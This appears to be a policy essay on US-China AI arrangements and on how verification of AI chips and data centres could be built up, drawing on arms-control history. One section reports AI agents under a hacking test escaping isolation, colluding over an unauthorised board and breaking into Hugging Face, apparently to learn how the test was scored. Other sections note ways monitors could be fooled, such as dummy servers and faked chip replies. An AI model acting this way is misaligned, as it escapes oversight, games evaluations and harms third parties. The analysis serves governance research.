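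In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, that commitment has widened in two years from nuclear weapons to all major military operations. Monitoring has not changed over the same period.

It is also hard to tell how far Trump wants to go. After the meeting, he spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). But in Shenzhen he had warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

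### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a separate accord with the heads of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

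An outside auditor provides more verification than anything in the arrangements with China. But China is not a party and would have little reason to trust an audit that an American company arranged for itself.

The accord could still help the incident channel indirectly, because companies with working internal controls would be better able to report incidents. But a government that relies on voluntary reports may have nothing to pass on when a company chooses not to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules at home obliging its leading AI developers to tell it when something goes badly wrong. The two would then have to settle how bad an incident must be before one warns the other, and probably hire technical staff.

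### Starting with talks

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two countries start by sharing methods for dealing with a few narrowly defined risks that they can treat as technical problems. Red lines and restrictions on releasing models might follow once gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina suggests similar first steps: exchanges on how to evaluate safety, joint exercises, agreed terms and a way to communicate about incidents. She calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic".

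In these proposals, growing trust is supposed to move the two countries from one stage to the next. This reasoning is weak because sharing safety methods gives neither side a chance to cheat, so it reveals little about whether either would. A government could attend every meeting, share some useful tests and still intend to break the first limit it signed. In Watson's model of starting small, partners learn about each other because they have something at stake from the beginning.

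Talks may do more to prepare experts than to build trust. The seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts spent years exchanging earthquake data, which revealed nothing about weapons, and had a tested monitoring network ready when governments wanted one. AI researchers could similarly practise monitoring on old or openly available models. But the Group had the clear task of designing a network to detect explosions, and general talks about AI risk might produce nothing as useful.

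玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gives the incident channel a bigger role. It calls for China and the United States to agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. It argues that without notifications nobody can build a record of cases, and without that record nobody can learn how the risks develop. This first stage would produce evidence that later rules could use, which is a more definite mechanism than trust.

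The channel might also create demand for monitoring. If an AI agent based in one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack, says Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times. Suppose the victim thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expects the other government to always admit an accident but to falsely claim one after half of its attacks. The claim would then raise the victim's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50 per cent to only 67 per cent.

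Now suppose the claim must come with technical records of what the agent did. Every honest government can supply them, but an attacker could fake them convincingly only one time in five. The probability that the incident was an accident then rises to 91 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) After a few frightening incidents, each government might therefore want the other to keep records that its own experts could examine. But those records could expose secrets, and Triolo expects that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

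### Baker's incomplete system

Baker proposes going beyond talks by building an incomplete verification system for AI early. He also wants researchers to develop affordable ways to check what chips are doing without revealing secrets. To support the incomplete system, he argues that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones.

Baker started with the strong systems and looked back, so his observation is little evidence of how often weak ones grow. Suppose there are four strong systems and each followed a weaker one. His observation would be equally true if states had signed five weak agreements, of which 80 per cent grew, or forty, of which 10 per cent did.

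It is also easy to find a weaker predecessor for almost any strong agreement. The chemical weapons ban got its inspectors after Western governments rejected a weak version, but even this treaty could count as following a weaker one, because an earlier agreement had banned the use of chemical weapons. The order of events also doesn't show that weaker agreements led to stronger ones, since the biggest advances in nuclear monitoring followed a change of Soviet leader and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

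This criticism weakens Baker's historical argument more than his recommendation. The recommendation only requires a weak system to help states act faster once they have the political will, not to create that will. The IAEA probably helped in this way after the discovery in Iraq. This is a good reason to build an incomplete system for AI, provided that it includes some inspectors and some right of access, both of which the 2026 arrangements lack.

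*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a later paper by Baker, Gabriel Kulp and others, describes six largely independent ways such a system could check on large-scale AI development. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. States could start with staff interviews and whistleblower programmes, which need the least preparation, and add the hardware as it becomes ready.

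To illustrate the effect of that order with invented numbers, suppose each of the three methods that rely on people has a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and each of the three hardware methods a 50 per cent chance.

| Methods in use | If all the methods are independent | If one threat silences all the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Three that rely on people | 49% | 20% |
| All six | 94% | 90% |

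In the second column, the three methods that rely on people all work or all fail together, so they provide no more assurance than one. A government that can frighten its engineers into silence would therefore do the most damage in the first stage, before the hardware is in place. China and the United States may also differ a lot in how safely an employee could report a violation, which would make an early system less balanced than its written terms suggest.

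In the 2025 paper, moving from one stage to the next depends on engineers solving a list of research problems, not on weak agreements growing by themselves. Governments could pay for that work before signing any agreement.

### Trial audits or a full treaty

Governments could also try out inspections before they agree on limits. Each could let the other's technicians audit a data centre doing ordinary commercial work, count its chips and compare the operator's records with its power use. Both would find out how long an audit takes, what it exposes and where the instruments fail. The audits wouldn't reveal whether either country was secretly training dangerous models, because each would choose a harmless site.

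Nuclear testing offers an encouraging precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took their own equipment to each other's test sites and measured one explosion at each. Two years later the governments agreed on a verification protocol for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which had lacked an adequate one since 1974. The political opening under Gorbachev made both steps possible, so the trial was not the only cause of the protocol, but it gave the negotiators real measurements to discuss.

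Trial inspections can also make hosts less willing to be inspected. Practice inspections helped American chemical companies accept the chemical weapons treaty, but Russian visits to Pfizer did not make drug companies any more willing to accept biological inspections. The two industries reacted differently partly because of what visitors might take away with them. A data centre holds models and customer data that are extremely easy to copy, so a badly designed audit could leave AI companies more hostile to inspections than before.

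The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 would impose a strict limit from the start. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs and the research most likely to lead to superhuman AI. It would also track AI chips and check what they were computing. Inspectors would have to locate the chips before they could check their use, but members would accept the limit, the tracking and the checks in the same agreement.

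That design avoids the main danger of a weak start, because no government has to go back later and ask a rival who is satisfied with the existing terms to accept inspectors. But it depends entirely on political will at the beginning. The draft acknowledges that this will does not yet exist, and warns that changes in how companies develop AI could make its system less effective. It is best read as a description of what states might agree to after a shock, when Baker's incomplete system would help them carry it out sooner.

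### Deadlines and exits

A first agreement can also state its purpose and when it ends. If it is meant to gain time to build better monitoring, it could name the monitoring that members expect by a certain date, and expire if they have not adopted it by then.

An expiry date could return some bargaining power to the states that want inspections. Suppose a weak agreement is worth 5 to a reluctant state, a strong one 3 and no agreement 0. That state will refuse inspectors if the weak agreement is permanent, but will accept them if it is about to expire, because the choice is then between 3 and 0. But if inspections would expose so many secrets that the strong agreement is worth −1, the state will let the weak agreement lapse, and everyone will lose its benefits.

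The threat to let an agreement expire also has to be believable. In early 2021, New START was days from expiring, and the Biden administration extended it for five years without the new verification measures that its predecessor had demanded. That was reasonable, because the old treaty was much better than nothing. Members of a first AI agreement may face the same choice, and a state that is reluctant to accept stronger verification has no reason to do so if it expects the others to extend the agreement anyway.

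Letting states leave at short notice also creates the risk that a state will stay only until it has what it wants, but a state may refuse to join an agreement it cannot leave. One compromise is to require a long notice period during which monitoring continues, so that the other members at least get a warning. For AI, a state that wants to leave might find a year's notice too long, while the remaining members might need more than a year to catch up with it.

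### The sceptics

Many experts doubt that any of these paths will lead to a treaty soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most US-China relations allow. In his view, China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder for both countries.

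On 16 November, the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. In principle, the United States could offer to ease these restrictions in exchange for inspections. It made a similar trade in the 1960s, when buyers of reactors and fuel accepted safeguards they disliked because they needed American supplies. But Bessent said after the summit that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy, as it tried to build its own. Brookings also wants any talks on export controls kept separate from the dialogue on risks, which may protect the dialogue from the trade dispute but would make it harder to trade chip access for inspections.

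McGuire and Chan are sceptical about a treaty but not about dialogue, which McGuire thinks could still build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, expected no breakthrough in November but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. She may be right, but such an agreement would be useful as a foundation only if somebody intends to build on it, and so far neither government has said that it wants to verify anything.

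Other sceptics would rather wait until verification is ready. DeSutter argues that unverifiable arms control rules tempt parties to cheat and lull the honest ones, an objection that applies with some force to secret training runs. Governments could still prepare for verification before signing anything. The American government began spending seriously on test-ban seismology four years before there was a treaty, because negotiations had shown that it could not detect underground explosions well enough. Serious negotiations on AI might prompt the same kind of spending without a weak agreement, though a dialogue that never reaches the subject of verification probably would not.

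A third worry is that early institutions will be hard to change. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes to warn that a central AI organisation could be slow and brittle. They thought locking in an inadequate one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

The United States and China have not yet built much of an institution to lock in, but their definition of an incident could be an early example. Chan expects the two sides to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would be easier to agree on than a lower one, and it would keep trivial reports out of the channel. But it would also exclude an agent that escaped from a laboratory and did no damage, which may be the most useful kind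 of warning. If any change required both governments' consent, the one with more escapes to hide could refuse to lower the threshold. They could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start to review the threshold every year and to exchange anonymous summaries of incidents below it.

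## Which conditions would decide the outcome for AI?

Whether the American and Chinese arrangements of 2026 eventually include inspectors depends partly on AI itself and partly on choices governments have yet to make. The older agreements give some idea of which conditions matter.

| Case | What monitors could see at first | What changed | Years the change took | What triggered it | Known cheating in the meantime |
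|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | From 1963, most tests in the air, under water and in space | A worldwide network that also detects small underground tests | 33 | The end of the Cold War, with the seismologists' design ready | No secret test confirmed |
| Missiles | From 1972, silos, submarines and large radars | Inspectors at bases and factories, until 2020 | 16 | Gorbachev's change of policy | The Krasnoyarsk radar |
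| Nuclear safeguards | From 1971, declared material | Wider access and environmental samples | 26 | The discovery of Iraq's programme | Iraq and North Korea |
| Biological weapons | Only what intelligence agencies could learn | Annual reports, which many members do not send | 14 to the reports; no inspectors after 54 | Distrust after Sverdlovsk | The Soviet programme and smaller ones |
| Chemical weapons | No ban on possession until 1997 | Inspectors from the day the ban took effect | 25 from the Soviet proposal of 1972 | Gorbachev's change of policy | No ban on possession to break, though Iraq broke the ban on use |
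| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Countries' own reports, plus independent measurements of the air | Licences for trade | 10 | Smuggling | Smuggling, then secret CFC-11 production after 2012 |

Monitoring grew stronger most where a political change made governments willing to accept it and somebody had a method or an organisation ready. It grew least for biological weapons, where forbidden work looks like permitted work, inspections could expose valuable secrets, and one government could stop the talks. The cases suggest seven questions about AI: how much time there is, whether outsiders can see a violation, whether inspections expose secrets, whether others can reverse a violator's gains, whether anyone would notice a failure and know who caused it, who can block change, and whether a technical staff exists.

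Six cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, because seven yes-or-no conditions can combine in 128 ways. The cases are also not independent. The end of the Cold War contributed to progress on testing, missiles and chemical weapons, and the defeat of Iraq led to both stronger safeguards and new talks on biological weapons. The conditions are best treated as reasons to expect one outcome or the other.

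### How much time is there?

Suppose that strengthening is equally likely to happen in any year and takes *L* years on average. The chance that it happens within *T* years is:

1 − exp(−*T*/*L*)

If strengthening takes 20 years on average and states have 5 years, the chance that it happens in time is about 22 per cent. If it takes 3 years on average, the chance is about 81 per cent. Major improvements took 33 years for nuclear testing, 16 for missiles and 26 for safeguards. The average is 25 years, which would give a chance of about 18 per cent. Even that is too high, because the average leaves out the biological weapons ban.

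A constant rate also fits the history badly, since most of the progress came in a rush between 1986 and 1997. It is more realistic to think of two stages: a wait for a shock or a new leader, then the work of building the monitoring. Suppose the wait lasts ten years on average and the work another six, as it did between the discovery in Iraq and the Additional Protocol. The chance of finishing both within five years is then about 14 per cent. If earlier preparation cuts the work to two years on average, the chance rises to about 26 per cent. It could not exceed 39 per cent even if the monitoring were ready to switch on, because the shock may come too late. (The ten-year wait is invented.)

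Nobody knows how long states have with AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that AI companies could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028, but the paper argues for a way to pause AI development, and other forecasters expect much slower progress. Negotiators also have to account for changes in the technology itself. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that nuclear weapons evolved over decades, whereas AI may change substantially while diplomats are still negotiating.

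A second deadline comes from the chip industry. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could require all of them to build in monitoring features. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that this concentration may not last. The paper cites an estimate that meters built into chips would need 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to become widespread. If work had started in earnest at the end of 2026, the meters would be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

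Time pressure is therefore a reason to fund the development of monitoring now, whether or not anyone signs an agreement, rather than rely on monitoring growing at its historical pace.

### Can outsiders see a violation?

Countries could count missile silos by satellite and detect nuclear explosions with seismometers, without the other side's permission. Outsiders can learn less about AI, because they can spot a large data centre but not tell what it is computing. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors used neutron detectors to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25. No measurement yet shows whether an AI system will do something harmful.

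Electricity use gives a rough idea of how much computing a site does, and software can do better with more data. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use, network traffic and chip activity. But those results come from cooperating data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. He also found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would cause a false alarm.

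AI chips are easier to track than secret data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them instead of searching for the data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites.

One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip answers with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds should be less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, include this among ten methods that they think the United States could put into practice within about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million to develop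 the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. A cheat could still fool the system by using unusually fast connections, taking over a server or extracting the chip's secret key. The method also provides no information about chips stored in a warehouse.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost at once, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its work on verification. But a count is easier to fake than it sounds. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly sent the real servers to China and allegedly showed inspectors dummies with the right labels and serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines work, in addition to checking their labels and serial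 numbers.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest choosing chips at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner who had smuggled the chips abroad would struggle to get them back in time. Honest owners could probably cope, since data centres already replace faulty chips. Operators of one group of 1,056 chips replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. The United States and China would presumably want a neutral collection point instead.

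On this condition, an agreement about where chips are has much better prospects than one about what they are doing.

### Can inspectors check the work without learning its secrets?

Fear of exposing secrets kept inspectors away from armies in the 1930s and drug factories in the 1990s. The trade-off between transparency and security is at least as severe for data centres, because the AI models they hold are easy to copy. Researchers are therefore designing checks that reveal only whether the computing work was allowed.

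In one design by Harack and colleagues, devices on a data centre's network record a short code, called a fingerprint, for every piece of data that passes. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different fingerprint. Later the operator sends the data behind some of the fingerprints to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and inspected together. Computers there confirm that the data match the fingerprints and test whether the work complied with the rules. Neither government sees the data, and only the result leaves the building.

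Checking a random sample of recorded jobs is quite effective. If 1 per cent of the jobs broke the rules, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that every job leaves a fingerprint and that the tests recognise forbidden jobs, so a hidden cable or a well-disguised job could defeat the system.

Engineers are working on the parts of a monitoring system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which would leave fewer devices to guard than monitoring every chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current feeding a chip to check the operator's account of the chip's work. The measurements came from an Nvidia H200 on a test system, so they don't show whether the method would work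 in a hostile government's data centre.

The table gives the authors' own estimates of when the main methods could be ready.

| Method | What it would show | When it could be ready | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Which chips are at a declared site | Almost immediately | Dummy servers and undeclared sites | MIRI |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | About a year | Faked replies; blind until the chip is online | Avellar and Grunewald |
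| New devices on the network | Whether the work matches the operator's account | Perhaps several months to design, build and install; unclear at scale | Nobody has shown that it works across many data centres | Harack and colleagues |
| A secure processor attached to each chip | What the chip has in its memory | Under two years to design and test one version | Needs protection against tampering | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
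| New meters inside chips | How much computation a chip has done | 5½ to 8 years, including time to spread | Chip makers must cooperate, and rivals must trust the design | Ansari |

Most of these estimates cover only engineering, not the time two governments that distrust each other would take to agree on a design. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties most need are the least developed. Some leading chips already have security features that could support private checks, but MIRI doubts these features would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

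Rules on military AI are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of rules on AI weapons. The Shenzhen understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions therefore covers one of the areas where strong monitoring is least likely to develop later. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice.

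### Could a cheat keep its gains?

Late detection does less damage if other states can undo the violation. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme after the Gulf War, and Syria gave up most of its chemical arsenal. But North Korea kept its undeclared plutonium and later tested nuclear weapons.

AI is closer to the North Korean case. Other governments might force a country that cheated to surrender its chips, which would limit how widely it could use a forbidden model. But they could not be sure of finding every copy of the model, and they could not make the country's researchers forget what they had learned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments might check limits on research as well as on chips. Some research, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites, could undermine monitoring.

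Monitors would need to catch a forbidden training run before it finished. If inspectors visit on random days, once a year on average, they have about an 8 per cent chance of arriving during a month-long run. With an average of twelve visits a year, the chance is about 63 per cent. Continuous records would help more than occasional visits, if somebody examined them promptly.

This condition is a strong reason against an agreement with weak monitoring of dangerous training. A state that cheated under the agreement's cover for a few years could gain a lasting advantage that stronger monitoring later would not remove.

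### Would anyone notice a failure?

A failure can create demand for better monitoring only if people find out about it and know who was responsible. The discovery in Iraq met both conditions, and reform followed within six years. After the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, people knew something had gone wrong but argued about the cause for thirteen years.

Some advocates of AI agreements expect a shock to change governments' minds. Baker and colleagues mention a near miss or a terrorist attack that used AI as possible triggers. They cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as events that led to deep and fairly quick cooperation. Events in July 2026 tested this idea on a small scale.

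From 11 to 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability, were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, investigated independently and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

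The incident did increase demand for monitoring inside the United States. OpenAI let outsiders investigate and paused some training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach, Axios reported. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do so. The White House accord, with its external auditors, followed. It is hard to know how much of this the incident caused. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had begun looking into AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its role, according to Axios.

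There is much less sign of new demand for monitoring between states. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September to set up an incident channel, but they had planned their talks on AI before the breach. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported that in mid-November senior officials were still contacting each other directly instead of through the channel. Neither government publicly asked for a right to inspect the other's data centres.

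This is a weak test, because both companies are based in the United States and no foreign government had a grievance. A deadly incident that crossed a border might have a much larger effect, but it might also be harder to attribute. OpenAI could examine its own systems and chose to publish what it found, whereas a government whose secret programme caused an accident would have good reason to stay silent.

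A spying scandal seems to have done more for one form of monitoring, tracking where chips go. In November, media reports linked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, to a suspected Chinese spy, a claim China's foreign ministry called unfounded. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who wants chip makers to track their products, said the affair had increased his colleagues' support, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). At the end of the month, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. The scandal therefore created demand for a method that was nearly ready. However, Congress wants tracking to keep chips away from China, and has shown no comparable interest in letting China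 check American data centres.

### Who can block stronger monitoring?

Because the talks on a biological weapons protocol required consensus, one government was able to stop them. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote. An agreement between the United States and China would give each country a veto, as the missile treaties did for the superpowers.

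Washington can extend some kinds of monitoring without China's consent. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would require makers of advanced chips to check where exported chips are. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress had not passed it by 3 December. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

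Companies can also obstruct monitoring, especially when governments depend on them for technical advice. In March 2026 the American semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that of course they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, governments should be wary of taking an industry's word for what is technically possible.

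Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test methods that an international agreement could later use. This is a sensible way to find out whether the technology works, but it can only be extended so far. Tracking shows where a chip is but not what it is being used for. Nvidia's sales to Chinese data centres are close to zero, according to The Standard, so the United States would learn little from the trackers about computing that China does with its own chips, and China would learn nothing from them about American computing.

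Lock-in is also something of a risk. If Chinese officials first encounter chip trackers as a tool for enforcing American export controls, they may be less willing to accept them later as a way for both countries to check on each other. The United States could reduce this risk by developing its tracking methods openly and letting Chinese engineers test them. On balance, this condition favours the growth of monitoring by one state over that of mutual monitoring.

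### Does anyone have the job of improving it?

Seismologists had a tested network ready in the 1990s, and the IAEA's staff had proposals ready after the discovery in Iraq, so governments could act sooner once they were willing. The biological weapons ban, by contrast, has a support unit of only four people.

The United States and China have no joint technical staff for AI, and economic officials lead their dialogue. There are already many ideas for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. But most of this work comes from universities and independent institutes, which cannot commit a government to anything or test equipment in a rival country's data centre.

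Even national agencies lack people. Avellar and Grunewald write that the American bureau that enforces chip export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would be enough. They therefore prefer methods that companies and private auditors can carry out. But a rival state would have more reason to trust a joint staff whose work it could see.

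This condition currently points towards weak monitoring staying weak, but governments could change it more easily than the others because hiring engineers doesn't require a breakthrough.

### When is a weak agreement worth signing?

These conditions bear on one choice, whether to sign a weak agreement now or hold out for a strong one. Signing is better if:

*b* − *c* + (*q*w − *q*h)*V* > 0

Here *b* is the benefit of the weak agreement in the meantime, and *c* is the harm from the cheating it shelters and the false confidence it creates. *V* is the value of having adequate monitoring in time. The chance of getting it is *q*w if states sign the weak agreement and *q*h if they hold out.

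Suppose *b* is 5, *c* is 12 and *V* is 100. The weak agreement then does 7 points more harm than good in the meantime, so signing is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of adequate monitoring by more than 7 percentage points.

Whether signing first helps depends on how it changes the chance of stronger monitoring later. In the two-stage example, preparation raised the chance of strengthening within five years from 14 to 26 per cent, while signing itself carried a 7-point loss. If governments would prepare only after signing, the 12-point gain exceeds that loss by 5 points. If they would prepare just as much anyway, signing adds nothing and they lose 7 points. If signing made them complacent and the chance fell from 26 to 20 per cent, they would lose 13 points.

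The harm done before monitoring improves matters as much as the growth in monitoring. An agreement limited to what the parties can already observe, such as the locations of large data centres, leaves little room to cheat under its cover. If that lowered the harm, *c*, from 12 to 3, the agreement would be worth signing even if its monitoring never improved. An unverifiable ban on dangerous training might have a much larger *c*, because the honest party could fall permanently behind while believing itself safe.

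These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones precisely. The formula is still useful because, to apply it, advocates of a weak agreement have to explain what signing would let governments do that they could not do otherwise.

### Terms that would help monitoring grow

Negotiators can choose what a first agreement contains, though not how visible AI is. The least demanding useful term is **data exchange**, in which each state could declare its large data centres, the chips in them and the chips it makes or imports. Inspectors need such a list before they can check whether anything is missing, and a false declaration gives them a specific claim to disprove, as North Korea's did in 1992. But the annual reports on biological work show that an exchange can stay weak for decades if nobody checks it, so the agreement should allow at least a few random checks from the start.

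**Trial inspections** would show both sides what a visit reveals. The 1988 measurements at American and Soviet nuclear test sites helped negotiators, but the visits to Pfizer did nothing to reassure drug companies, so the design of a trial matters. A data centre with no valuable models would be a good first site. Baker and colleagues also want experts to try to defeat the verification methods. Such tests might have exposed a trick like the dummy servers before anyone relied on serial numbers.

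**A ban on concealment** places little burden on states and makes national technical means more useful. The 1972 missile agreements contained one, and satellites later found the Krasnoyarsk radar, though they might well have found it without the ban. For AI, the ban could cover methods of hiding a data centre that Wasil and colleagues list, such as building it underground, placing it inside a power plant or pumping its heat into a lake. Harack and colleagues add that states should keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment. That separation would remove one reason for refusing inspectors later.

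**Review dates** have a mixed record. The first review of the ABM Treaty changed nothing, whereas the Montreal Protocol's members repeatedly tightened its limits because they had a quick procedure for doing so. AI agreements need such a procedure even more, since better algorithms outdate any fixed limit on computation. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its computation threshold without Parliament's full approval. Two rival states are unlikely to give an outside body that power. They could instead agree that inspections will increase on a set date unless both vote to stop them, so neither could block the increase alone. A state that strongly objected could still leave the agreement.

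**A technical secretariat** is the condition with the best evidence, which comes from the IAEA's work after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme and from the organisation that built the nuclear test-ban monitoring network. Creating an office is not enough. The Standing Consultative Commission handled American and Soviet complaints for years without pressing for inspectors. An AI secretariat should have its own engineers and test equipment, and instructions to build and test better monitoring. A clause committing the parties to adopt methods that pass joint tests would let its improvements become part of the agreement.
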